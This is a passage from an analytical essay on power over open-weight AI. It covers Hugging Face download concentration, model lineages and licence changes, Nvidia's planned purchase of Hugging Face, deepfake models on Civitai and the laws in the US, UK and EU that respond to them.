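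The most downloaded account that year, ahead of those of every laboratory and big technology company, was the community account of LM Studio, a program for running models at home. It had 16.4 percent of downloads. Accounts like this one convert other developers' models, often by quantizing them, so that they run on ordinary computers. Three such accounts together had more than 22 percent of downloads. Longpre and colleagues compare these accounts to cloud providers because they turn large models into something people can use. The people who run these accounts choose which models to convert and how much to compress them. Compression can change a model's behavior: a quantized copy of R1 1776 went back to refusing questions about Tiananmen.

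A download of LM Studio's compressed copy of a Qwen model could count for LM Studio or for Alibaba, which developed Qwen. In the ranking of accounts, it counts for LM Studio. To trace the decline of Google, Meta and OpenAI, Longpre and colleagues credited the original developer, so the decline isn't just an effect of other people repackaging those companies' models. Both methods are reasonable, since LM Studio chose how to compress the model and Alibaba chose the data it learned from.

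As more people began modifying models, they had less information about the data used to train them. In 2022, 79.3 percent of downloads were of models whose developers had disclosed the training data and made it available. By 2025 the share was 39 percent. Developers may have become more secretive, or users may have moved to models from developers who had always been secretive. Either way, investigators can get the training data for a smaller share of downloads.

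### What a download count misses

Download counts are a poor measure of use. A hosting company can download Llama once and serve it to a million people, while a student might download five models and open only one. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that downloads are a proxy, better for showing trends than exact shares.

In their list of the ten most downloaded models of all time, three belong to individual users and are named "fav_models", "misc" and "dependencies". These look like collections of files that some popular program fetches automatically, although the researchers tried to filter out automatic downloads. Some of the rise of individual users may therefore come from software that relies on files in somebody's personal account. That person has a kind of power, since deleting the files could break the program, but this is hardly what people mean by democratizing AI.

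The count also leaves out closed models, which nobody can download. Longpre and colleagues cite research by Nagle and Yue that found closed models accounted for 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue. So when Google's or OpenAI's share on Hugging Face falls, the company may have moved its best models behind a paid service. OpenAI's open models from 2021 to 2025 are mostly older tools for recognizing speech and images, but few people would conclude that the company lost influence over AI in those years.

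Four of the paper's nine authors, including one of the two project leads, work for Hugging Face. The company benefits from the idea that power is spreading on its site, though the authors also reported the fall in disclosure, which is less flattering. A bigger limitation is that the study needed the company's internal logs, because outsiders can see only a model's downloads over the past 30 days. Longpre and colleagues published their full dataset, so others can check the analysis, but anyone who wants equally precise figures for 2026 will need Hugging Face's permission.

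### Measuring concentration

Economists often summarize how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each participant's share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four developers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of downloads, the index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. If fifty developers have 2 percent each, it is 50 × 0.02² = 0.02. A single developer with the whole market would have an index of 1. Squaring gives large shares extra weight, so one developer with 40 percent adds 0.16, while four with 10 percent each add 0.04 in total.

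In their 2023 guidelines, the American antitrust agencies count a market as highly concentrated if its concentration index is above 0.18. In 2021, the index for Hugging Face downloads was about 0.3 for developers and 0.6 for countries. (Longpre and colleagues give the two figures in the opposite order, probably by mistake. The United States had more than 60 percent of downloads, which alone puts the index for countries above 0.36.) Both indexes then fell steeply, before rising again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen grew.

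The shares of the ten most downloaded accounts in the year to August 2025 give a concentration index of about 0.05, roughly what twenty accounts with equal shares would give. Crediting the original developers for repackaged copies would raise the index. By the usual standards, the market still has plenty of competition.

The index is partly named after Albert Hirschman, the economist who wrote about exit and voice. It measures something close to exit, because a low number means that a dissatisfied user has many other developers to choose from. It doesn't measure voice, which is the say people have in what a developer does. A town's only water company has an index of 1, but if the residents elect its board, they have more control over it than over fifty equally popular brands of bottled water. Likewise, an index of 0.30 or 0.02 for AI models doesn't show whether anybody outside the developers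 has a vote on how the models behave. On Hugging Face, almost nobody does, and the fall in the index since 2021 didn't change that.

### Family trees

People who modify a model on Hugging Face can record which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected these records for 1.86 million models and used them to draw family trees.

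One tree begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and includes 146 derivatives over five generations. Of these, 18 derive directly from IBM's model, five as fine-tuned versions and 13 as quantized copies. Only two of the fine-tuned versions have descendants, and one has far more than the other. Most of the tree therefore depends on choices that IBM did not make. Other trees are much larger, and some models have nearly 40 generations of ancestors.

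People who modify open models seem to make similar changes without coordinating. Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptions that uploaders had attached to their models and found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more, on average, than either resembled the parent. For instance, base models often list support for many languages, but their descendants list fewer and fewer, and English is the one that most often remains. The Māori broadcaster that builds its own speech models does benefit from openness, but it is an exception to this trend.

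Licenses also change from parent to child. In roughly 48,000 of 320,065 recorded links, or about 15 percent, the child had a different license from its parent. Most changes were from restrictive licenses, such as those for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, to permissive ones. Gemma's license requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include a copy of the agreement, and it forbids some uses, including pornography. When a Gemma model's license changed, the new one was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions.

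An uploader who is bound by Google's terms generally can't release other people from them by choosing a different license from a menu. A company that downloads a third-generation model marked "MIT" may therefore think it can use the model however it likes, even though it may be breaking the terms of the first generation. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pressure to be open outweighs the fear of being sued. Carelessness could also explain some of the license changes, since permissive licenses are by far the most common on the site. Few developers seem to enforce their terms against people who drop them.

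Nobody elected Google or Meta to write these rules, so the public loses no democratic control when they disappear, but it does lose an example of how public rules might work. If a legislature required every modified version of an open-weight model to carry a warning from the original, thousands of strangers would have to pass the warning on, and many of them don't pass on the terms they have already agreed to.

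Documentation also gets thinner as models are modified. On Hugging Face, a model's documentation is its model card, a page describing how the model was made and what its limits are. A third of all models have no card. Models with recorded relatives nearly always have one, but a derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 percent of derivatives have cards with phrases such as "automatically generated". A short card with a link to the original may be enough for a quantized copy, but it leaves a real gap for a fine-tuned model, because only the person who did the fine-tuning knows which examples they used.

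### Tracing a fault through the generations

Suppose the clinic in the invented town downloads a model to sort its patients' messages. A large company trained the original version. A startup fine-tuned it on medical questions, a user known only by a nickname fine-tuned it again to give shorter answers, and a volunteer quantized the result. The clinic adds its own system prompt, and the model then tells a woman with chest pain that she can wait until Monday.

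If all the earlier versions are still on Hugging Face, the statistician at the nearby college can download each one, test it on the same messages and find the first version that makes the mistake. With four versions, this might take her a day, and a court or regulator could use her results. She could do nothing like this with a closed model, which is one of the best arguments for open weights as a condition of oversight.

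She may not get that far, though. The family tree includes only the links people chose to record, and Laufer and colleagues found no way to count the rest. The startup may have deleted its version. If one of the ancestors is a merge, made by combining the weights of two or more models, the fault may not be present in any of the original models. If she does find that the fault began with the second fine-tuning, she will have only a nickname and perhaps an email address for whoever did it.

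The person behind the nickname may not deserve the blame either. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. The startup can say that its version passed its tests, and the company that trained the first version can cite a license that forbids medical use, though that license may have been lost.

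Fixing the fault is harder than finding it, because a corrected release doesn't repair the versions others have made from the old one. Their makers have to rebuild them from the new release, and according to the framework, nothing guarantees they will. For IBM's Granite family, the makers of 146 models would have to be persuaded to rebuild them, and then everyone who had downloaded one of those models would have to be persuaded to replace it.

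The clinic is the only party in this example that is easy to find. A law that held it responsible for what its model tells patients would not depend on tracing the model's origins, and it would give the clinic a reason to prefer models with known makers and good documentation. But a small clinic would be blamed for faults it lacked the skill to detect.

### Hugging Face's own rules

Hugging Face could start addressing these problems without waiting for new laws. The site already stores each model's license and, where the uploader recorded it, the model's parent, so software could flag any license that is looser than the parent's. The company could also ask for a named contact or a summary of the fine-tuning data before it accepts an upload. Laufer and colleagues note that changes to the site's forms affect what developers report. Some uploaders would get around the new rules by not naming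 a parent or by using another site, but most people choose the easiest option on a form.

Hugging Face already decides which models may stay on its platform, since it writes the content policy and its staff judge whether a model breaks it. They can ask the uploader for changes, limit who may download the model or remove it. In June 2022 they had to deal with GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously racist internet forum. He had used bots running the model to post thousands of messages on the same forum. Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then, after a public argument in which researchers took both sides, blocked all downloads.

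Many people would agree with that decision, and Hugging Face made it more openly than most companies would have. Kilcher and the researchers who objected to the model could argue their cases, but the company was free to ignore them all. It could use the same procedure to remove a model that embarrassed an important customer, and neither the uploader nor the people who relied on the model could turn to a public body on the site.

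Removal also has a limited effect. Anyone who downloaded GPT-4chan before the block still has it and can post it elsewhere. This limit matters more for image models that generate fake nudes of real people. Hugging Face controls access only to its own site, but that is still a lot of control, because most people look for models there and a lot of software downloads its files from the site by default.

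### Nvidia's agreement to buy the platform

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion toward keeping employees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). More than 200,000 companies use the platform, as do 18 million developers, researchers and other individuals.

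Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised in the announcement that Hugging Face "will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". He also said it will continue to accept models from every developer and support other companies' clouds and chips, and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's computing power to build or deploy a model there. The announcement doesn't mention who will write the rules on hosting and removal after the sale, or whether users will have any say in them.

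The promises don't all have the same standing. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks whether executives keep their word, notes that three of them appear in Nvidia's filing with the American securities regulator, while the promise not to require Nvidia's computing power comes from Huang alone. Even the filing mainly protects investors, who can sue over misleading statements, and is unlikely to give a developer in Nairobi any claim against Nvidia if the company breaks a promise in 2029.

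Nvidia has good commercial reasons to keep the platform open, at least for now. It sells chips to people who run models, and a site with every model creates more demand for chips than a site with only some. But Nvidia would also own the place where its competitors distribute their work. It describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models, though it was not among the ten most downloaded developers in Longpre and colleagues' figures for the year to August 2025. As the owner, it could give its own models better positions on the site. It could also make software for its chips the default, so that users of rival chips would have to change the settings. From the download logs, it could presumably learn which customers have started trying models built for other hardware.

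The purchase is one of several similar deals. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* lists a $20 billion agreement with the chipmaker Groq and a $6 billion one with Poolside, which builds open-weight models. The payments company Stripe also agreed to buy OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, for $7.5 billion.

The sale has not closed and still needs regulators' approval. In late October Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking how the deal would affect competition. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says officials wanted to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, which is part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. *美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging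 Face一事* (鲍) adds that officials have asked whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq's processors. An inquiry isn't evidence of wrongdoing, and many end without a lawsuit.

This is the clearest case of public power over Hugging Face so far. The Justice Department can demand documents, question the companies and sue to stop the sale. It answers to an elected president, and Congress wrote the law it enforces.

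Competition law is narrow in scope, however. If the department concludes that AMD and Google can still reach their customers through Hugging Face, it will probably have no grounds to object, even if users have no say in the site's rules. The department declined to comment on the inquiry but said it would keep prioritizing advancing "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after two weeks of scandal, according to *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026). The board had opened an investigation after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded by reaffirming his company's commitment to open source, according to *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (Le Monde Informatique,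 2026), but nobody outside Nvidia could be sure that the new chief executive would keep Huang's promises.

The uncertainty lasted less than two weeks. On November 17 the board ruled out Huang's return, but on November 23 it voted unanimously to reinstate him, effective immediately. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the board had received input from senior levels of the US government and was confident that he posed no national security risk. The board's investigation continues. On December 4 EconoTimes reported that Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, and that Delangue said the leadership changes had not stopped it.

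The person who vouches for the platform's openness left and came back within two weeks. The board that decided this answers to shareholders and had consulted officials in private. The people who had uploaded 3 million models could only read about it in the news.

### What the spread of downloads leaves in place

Two years before the sale, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that this sort of outcome was likely. In *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), they break AI down into models, data, labor, software frameworks and computing power. They write that openness has real benefits, because outsiders can examine a system, reuse it and build on it. But they conclude that openness alone doesn't disturb the concentration of power in the industry, because publishing a model doesn't redistribute the computing power, the data or the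 routes by which products reach people. Giving away a framework can even strengthen a company's position, because what outside developers build with Meta's or Google's framework fits easily into that company's own systems.

The download figures are partly evidence against the view that openness leaves all power where it was. In about three years, Google, Meta and OpenAI lost nearly all their hold on the open models people use. Individuals with no company behind them now account for more downloads than companies do, and a laboratory in Hangzhou that few Americans had heard of in 2023 has overtaken Meta. People who run open models can choose from far more developers than in 2021, and can modify those developers' models. Widder and other critics of openness would have trouble explaining these changes if they held that openness never shifts power.

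Longpre and colleagues see a growing inequality between users of small models and users of large ones, and much of their claim holds up. The mean size of downloaded models grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Half of all downloads are still of models small enough for a phone, while a minority of users with serious hardware run models thousands of times larger. Most people are free to run a published model with a trillion parameters but don't have the hardware to do it.

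Most downloads are now of models without available training data, as Widder, Whittaker and West would have predicted. Control of computing power has hardly changed. Nvidia still dominates the chip market, and it makes little difference to the company whether people download a model from Meta or from DeepSeek, as long as they run it on Nvidia's chips. The concentration index can be close to 1 for hardware even when it is 0.05 for models.

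Every download in Longpre and colleagues' study went through Hugging Face, which may soon belong to Nvidia, the dominant chipmaker. Anyone who distrusts Nvidia can copy the weights to another site, and Alibaba already runs a comparable platform in China, called ModelScope. Nvidia would therefore have less control than the owner of a closed model, because it couldn't take back copied files. But a rival site would start without Hugging Face's discussions and its records of which models were built from which, and existing software would still look for files on Hugging Face. Developers with their own servers and engineers could move most easily, while everyone else would wait to see which models Nvidia kept.

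## Stable Diffusion and deepfake models: people affected by modifications they could not refuse

A developer who distrusts the new owner of Hugging Face can move to another site, and a user who dislikes a model can stop using it. Neither option helps a woman when a stranger has trained an image generator to reproduce her face. She may never have used AI, she did not agree to any license, and she may not know the model exists until somebody sends her a picture it made.

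Deepfakes are realistic synthetic pictures or videos of identifiable people. Many of the models that produce them derive from Stable Diffusion, which was released in 2022.

### The release of Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits a researcher at the company Runway and another at LMU Munich with leading the work. Seger and colleagues later identified its language about empowering billions of people as being about democratizing use. Stability AI gave the weights to researchers first, then released them to everyone on August 22, 2022. Willison wrote a week later that the crucial difference from OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, was that "they released the whole thing". Anyone with a good enough graphics card could run it at home.

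Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards, a license and a filter. The license allowed commercial use but forbade uses such as breaking the law, generating false information and discriminating against people. Anyone who passed the model on had to include the license, and anyone who built a service on it had to show the license to users. The company described ethical and legal use as "your responsibility". The filter removed pictures the user might not want, and users could readily adjust it.

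Neither safeguard gave any power to the people in the pictures. A license is an agreement between a developer and whoever downloads the model, so a woman who appears in a picture made by someone else generally can't enforce it. Stability AI could try to enforce it, but it would first have to find out what a user had done on a home computer.

People soon began sharing adapters for the model. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that users load alongside a base model to make it better at one style or subject, without changing the base model's own weights. An illustrator might use one to keep a character consistent from page to page. Other adapters are made to generate images of a single real person.

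### Counting models of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute tried to count the deepfake models that anyone could download, using two methods.

The researchers started with Civitai, a site for sharing image models where uploaders label their work. After checking that the label "Celebrity" almost always meant photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person, they collected every model with that label up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, which people had downloaded about 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022.

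The researchers looked more closely at models on Civitai and Hugging Face whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer family of open image models. They left out models that hardly anybody used and labeled the remaining 15,349 by hand from their names and descriptions. They judged that 2,083 were meant to depict real people, and that 2,008 of those, or 96 percent, were meant to depict women.

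Most of the women in the popular models were actors or musicians, but the "Celebrity" label covered less famous people too. More than 1,000 models also had an Instagram label, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The numbers count models, not abusive pictures. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, so they could not measure how many of the models produce sexual ones. Some people presumably wanted the models for fan art or satire. In the sample labeled by hand, only 257 models of real people, about 12 percent, had names that suggested sexual content, mostly because they named performers in pornography. Hawkins and colleagues suspect this figure understates the problem, since Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people and uploaders had a reason to be discreet. The count also leaves out models that people made at home or traded in private.

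Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which makes a closed image generator, while doing the research. The paper discloses this, and its counts come from records that the two sites made public. Those records are a point in favor of openness, because the researchers could show how large the trade had become without any company's permission, whereas nobody outside a closed service can count the pictures it makes in private.

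### Why one willing person is enough

Suppose 1,000 people could each make a model of a particular woman, and each of them is 99.9 percent certain not to. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so there is a 63 percent chance that at least one goes ahead. With 5,000 people the chance is above 99 percent. If the same people had to vote on whether the model should exist, they would reject it almost unanimously.

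Decentralization lets each user act without asking the others, which is usually good. The broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori would have waited a long time for most AI users to take an interest. But the broadcaster works with the communities whose voices it records. When someone makes a sexual deepfake, the maker benefits from the model and the woman depicted is harmed, yet her refusal plays no part in the decision.

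A vote would not fully protect her either, because others could outvote her. She needs a right that holds regardless of what the majority wants, and a public body that enforces it.

A small group did much of the uploading. On Civitai, 2,804 accounts had uploaded at least one "Celebrity" model, and a single account was responsible for 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites could slow uploads by banning the busiest uploaders. That would probably help with new models, but neither the uploader nor Stability AI can recall the copies people already have.

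### Civitai and the companies that handled its payments

Civitai had more power than Stability AI over these models because it stored the files and could delete them. Its rules prohibited showing real people "in any mature or suggestive context", but in practice this covered the sample pictures on the site and not the images users could generate with a model at home. Someone could ask Civitai to remove a model of herself, but she had to find it first.

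Hugging Face's written policy was stricter because it banned content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented. In their hand-labeled sample, Hawkins and colleagues found 197 models of real people on Hugging Face, about 4 percent of the models they examined there, and 1,884 on Civitai, about 18 percent. The stricter policy may explain some of the gap, but so may differences between the sites' users and between the popularity cutoffs the researchers had to use. They found no sign on Hugging Face, either, that any of the people depicted had consented.

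According to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*, Civitai had also let users offer a reward, in a virtual currency bought with real money, for the best model of a person they chose. Many of the requests were for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. At least one was for a private person with no significant presence online.

404 Media had reported repeatedly on Civitai's part in making sexual deepfakes, but the models stayed on the site. Civitai changed its policy only after pressure from the companies that processed its card payments. *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes a first concession, in which Civitai stopped people from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find. Civitai still lost its card processor in May 2025 and announced that card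 payments would stop on May 23, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

On May 22 Civitai announced that it was removing every model and image of a real person. Its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said the partners required it to finish within the week. Civitai also cited new American and European rules, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The American Take It Down Act had become law that same month, so the threat of legal trouble may have influenced the payment processors as well.

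Within weeks, the payment companies got Civitai to ban depictions of real people, which the women depicted by the models had been unable to do in two and a half years. The companies could hold Civitai to account by cutting off its income, but no voter had asked them to, and they were free to demand less or more. The ban covered even a respectful portrait of a singer, and an artist who objected had no public body to complain to.

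Civitai let uploaders access their files for a short time before deleting them. Users hurried to finish an archive they had already begun organizing on Discord. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the banned models had reappeared on Hugging Face, whose policy already forbade them. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Many other creators moved to a rival site, Tensor.Art, until it announced its own restrictions in July 2025, again under pressure from payment processors.

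The ban probably reduced the harm. A large public catalog with labels and a search box makes abuse easy for people who would never join an archiving effort, and some of them drop out with every move to a new site. The ban also pushed part of the trade into places where researchers can't count it.

### The case for punishing people and leaving weights alone

Defenders of open weights can fairly reply that closed services have caused similar harm. The image-editing scandal on X in early 2026 involved Grok, a model that nobody could download. They can add that governments can punish the people who make, order and publish sexual deepfakes, and the sites that host them, without taking image models away from illustrators. Restricting Stable Diffusion itself would achieve little now, since people already have copies.

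The first American prosecution fits this reply. A man in Columbus, Ohio, harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images between December 2024 and June 2025. He also posted abuse images made with the faces of local boys. According to the US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*, he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. A ban on downloading weights might not have stopped him. It might have reduced the number of services he could use, because website operators can download open models too. But the prosecutors did not say whether the services he used ran on open models.

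When harm comes to light, the company running a closed model can restrict it for everyone at once, as X did when it limited Grok's image tools within weeks. No company can do that for an open model on thousands of private computers, so the law has to deal with its users one at a time.

### What the Take It Down Act has achieved

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are real photographs or AI forgeries. The man in Ohio was the first person convicted under it. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 and received 15 years in September, though the sentence also covered cyberstalking and the images of children. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that local police charged him with misdemeanors after the first complaints and released him. He went on harassing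 his victims until more women came forward and the FBI took over.

By July 2026 federal prosecutors had won three cases involving manipulated images, each against a man with several victims. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) reports that Court Watch, a publication that follows court filings, doubts whether the Act will help in isolated cases, such as when a classmate or former boyfriend makes a few pictures of one woman. Prosecutors have limited time, and a man with many victims leaves more evidence.

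Websites have been easier targets. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) describes the first seizure under the Act, of the site CFake and a related domain. French investigators found that CFake held about 300,000 images depicting some 14,000 people. Cole's *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026) reports that the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 more sites in September under a 2023 state law. The US Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) reports that two more were seized in October.

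The main changes at websites since 2025, and what lay behind them, were:

| Date | What happened | Pressure behind it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | MrDeepfakes, a huge site for sexual deepfakes, shuts down | An investigation by Canadian, German and other journalists |
| May 2025 | Civitai bans models and images of real people | Payment processors and, by Civitai's account, new laws |
| July 2025 | Civitai blocks visitors from Britain | The Online Safety Act |
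| June 2026 | The US government seizes CFake, and French police arrest a suspected administrator | A tip from Italian police, then the Take It Down Act |
| September 2026 | New York prosecutors seize 12 sites | State criminal law |
| October 2026 | American authorities seize two more sites | A joint operation with foreign police |

In 2025 most of the pressure on distributors came from journalists and payment companies, and in 2026 most came from public prosecutors enforcing laws that elected legislatures had passed. That supports the defenders' view that governments can act against distributors without restricting weights. But authorities seized only sites that published pictures, and anyone who had already downloaded a model kept it.

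The Act's rules for platforms have the same limit. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to let people report intimate images, and to remove a reported image and "known identical copies" within 48 hours of a valid request (Federal Trade Commission [FTC], 2026). But someone with a model of the victim can use it to produce a new picture that nobody has reported yet. And because the duty concerns images, it does not seem to give the victim any way to have the model itself taken down.

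The day after the deadline, the FTC wrote to 12 companies that sell "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It warned them of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation for apparently failing to offer victims a way to request removal. Under this part of the Act, a company could keep selling the tool as long as it added a complaint form and acted on the complaints, although publishing the fake images can still be a crime.

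Minnesota has gone further and banned nudification technology. In July 2026 xAI sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the apps but thinks xAI is right because he considers the law far too broad. Free speech groups have also warned that people could misuse the 48-hour rule to have lawful material removed. These objections deserve weight, since a platform with two days to decide will often find it safest to delete. They also mean that American lawmakers may struggle to restrict tools, as opposed to pictures, whether the weights are open or closed.

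### British law on making the tools

British law now applies earlier, when someone creates or requests an intimate deepfake. Parliament passed this ban in the summer of 2025, in *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 138* (2025), but ministers brought it into force only in February 2026. *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiggin, attributes the sudden activity to the outcry over Grok. Grok is a closed service, but the ban also applies to people who run open models at home.

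The Crime and Policing Act 2026 then made it an offense to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a tool that generates fake intimate images, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. Two ministers, Hanson and Levitt (2026), explain in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the government proposed this in response to an amendment by Baroness Bertin and in line with its own strategy on violence against women and girls. Democratic control is supposed to work this way, with a member of a legislature raising a problem and the government answering with a binding rule.

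According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, the definition of such a tool includes "information in electronic form". It can therefore cover a model file, and police could act against the maker of an adapter before anyone has posted a picture. It might also raise questions about general models like Stable Diffusion, which people can misuse but mostly don't. Prosecutors and courts will have to decide which models it covers. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives June 29, 2026, as the date the Act takes effect, so it is too early to judge how well it works.

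Ofcom has meanwhile turned to the sites where pictures circulate. In September 2026 it opened an enforcement program for adult sites and messaging services, and it has since begun its first investigations. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that Ofcom has dealt with 25 services it considers high risk. Several are adopting StopNCII, which creates digital fingerprints of reported pictures so that participating services can block copies. Victims then don't have to report the same picture repeatedly, but each new picture from a model has a new fingerprint.

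Several other services responded by blocking British users. Civitai had done the same in July 2025, saying that it could not feasibly comply with the Online Safety Act. The forum post *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images* (2025) reproduces its notice. A block can end enforcement. Ofcom's *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026) concerns a suicide forum that had blocked most British visitors. Ofcom concluded that it had no further legal route, because any other change would affect users worldwide and so was beyond British jurisdiction. It is working with the government on stronger powers.

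The Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, takes a broader view of his reach and told victims that his office can act "as long as that website is accessible from Manhattan". Seizing a site takes it offline everywhere, while a block only keeps out visitors from one country. If a site hosts a model of a woman in Leeds and then blocks Britain, her neighbors can no longer easily download it, but people elsewhere still can, and any of them can send her the pictures they make with it.

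## The EU AI Act and the American ban debate: what law can reach after release

The European Union's AI Act regulates the companies that develop and supply AI models, including those that give the weights away, whereas laws on deepfakes deal mostly with pictures and the people who make them. The United States has no comparable law, but in 2026 its government considered banning Chinese open-weight models, which more and more American companies were using.

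### What the Act requires of developers

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks competently. Nobody can list all those tasks in advance, so regulators go mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters (essentially weights) typically takes about that much compute.

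The Act's term for whoever develops such a model and supplies it in the EU under its own name is the "provider", even if the provider is in another country and charges nothing. When a developer uploads a model to Hugging Face, the developer is the provider and Hugging Face isn't. A provider has five duties:

1. Keep documentation of how it trained and tested the model, including the test results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
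2. Give companies that build on the model the information they need to use it properly.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the content it used for training.
5. Appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare either kind of documentation or appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data because, as the Commission points out, publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about that data.

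To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information. The license must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It can't ban commercial use or limit the number of users, so Llama 3.1 doesn't qualify because of its license's clause about 700 million monthly users. A license may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate. The provider can't require money, personal data or exposure to advertising in exchange for the model, but it can sell optional support.

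These conditions are less strict than the Open Source Initiative's standard definition, so a model can be open source under European law without meeting it.

The Act's reason for the exemption is that open models already "ensure high levels of transparency". This is only partly true. Researchers with the weights of DeepSeek's R1 could find its political refusals, but they couldn't find out who had asked for them or what DeepSeek's own tests had shown. The exemption lets a provider skip the documentation of training and testing that might have helped with both. The AI Office can still question such a provider, but the provider may not have kept the records needed to answer.

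### Where the exemption ends

The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced capabilities to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1's largest version took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

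A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but not that safeguards make it harmless. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The exemption probably ends here because publication can replace some reports to a regulator but not testing before release. Outsiders may find a dangerous ability sooner in an open model than in a closed one, but by then anyone who wants to misuse the model has a copy.

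The Act expects providers to keep assessing and reducing systemic risks for as long as a model is in use. Open-weight developers will find this duty especially hard to meet because they can't correct the copies on other people's machines. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, acknowledges this problem. The code emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

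Compute is also an imperfect guide to risk. A developer that distills a stronger model doesn't have to count the compute used to train the stronger one. It could therefore produce a very capable model below the threshold, and the Commission would have to notice the model and classify it on its own initiative.

### The one-third rule

People who fine-tune a general-purpose model may change it enough to become providers of a new one. The Act doesn't specify when this happens, so the Commission proposed that a modifier should normally count as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

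For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

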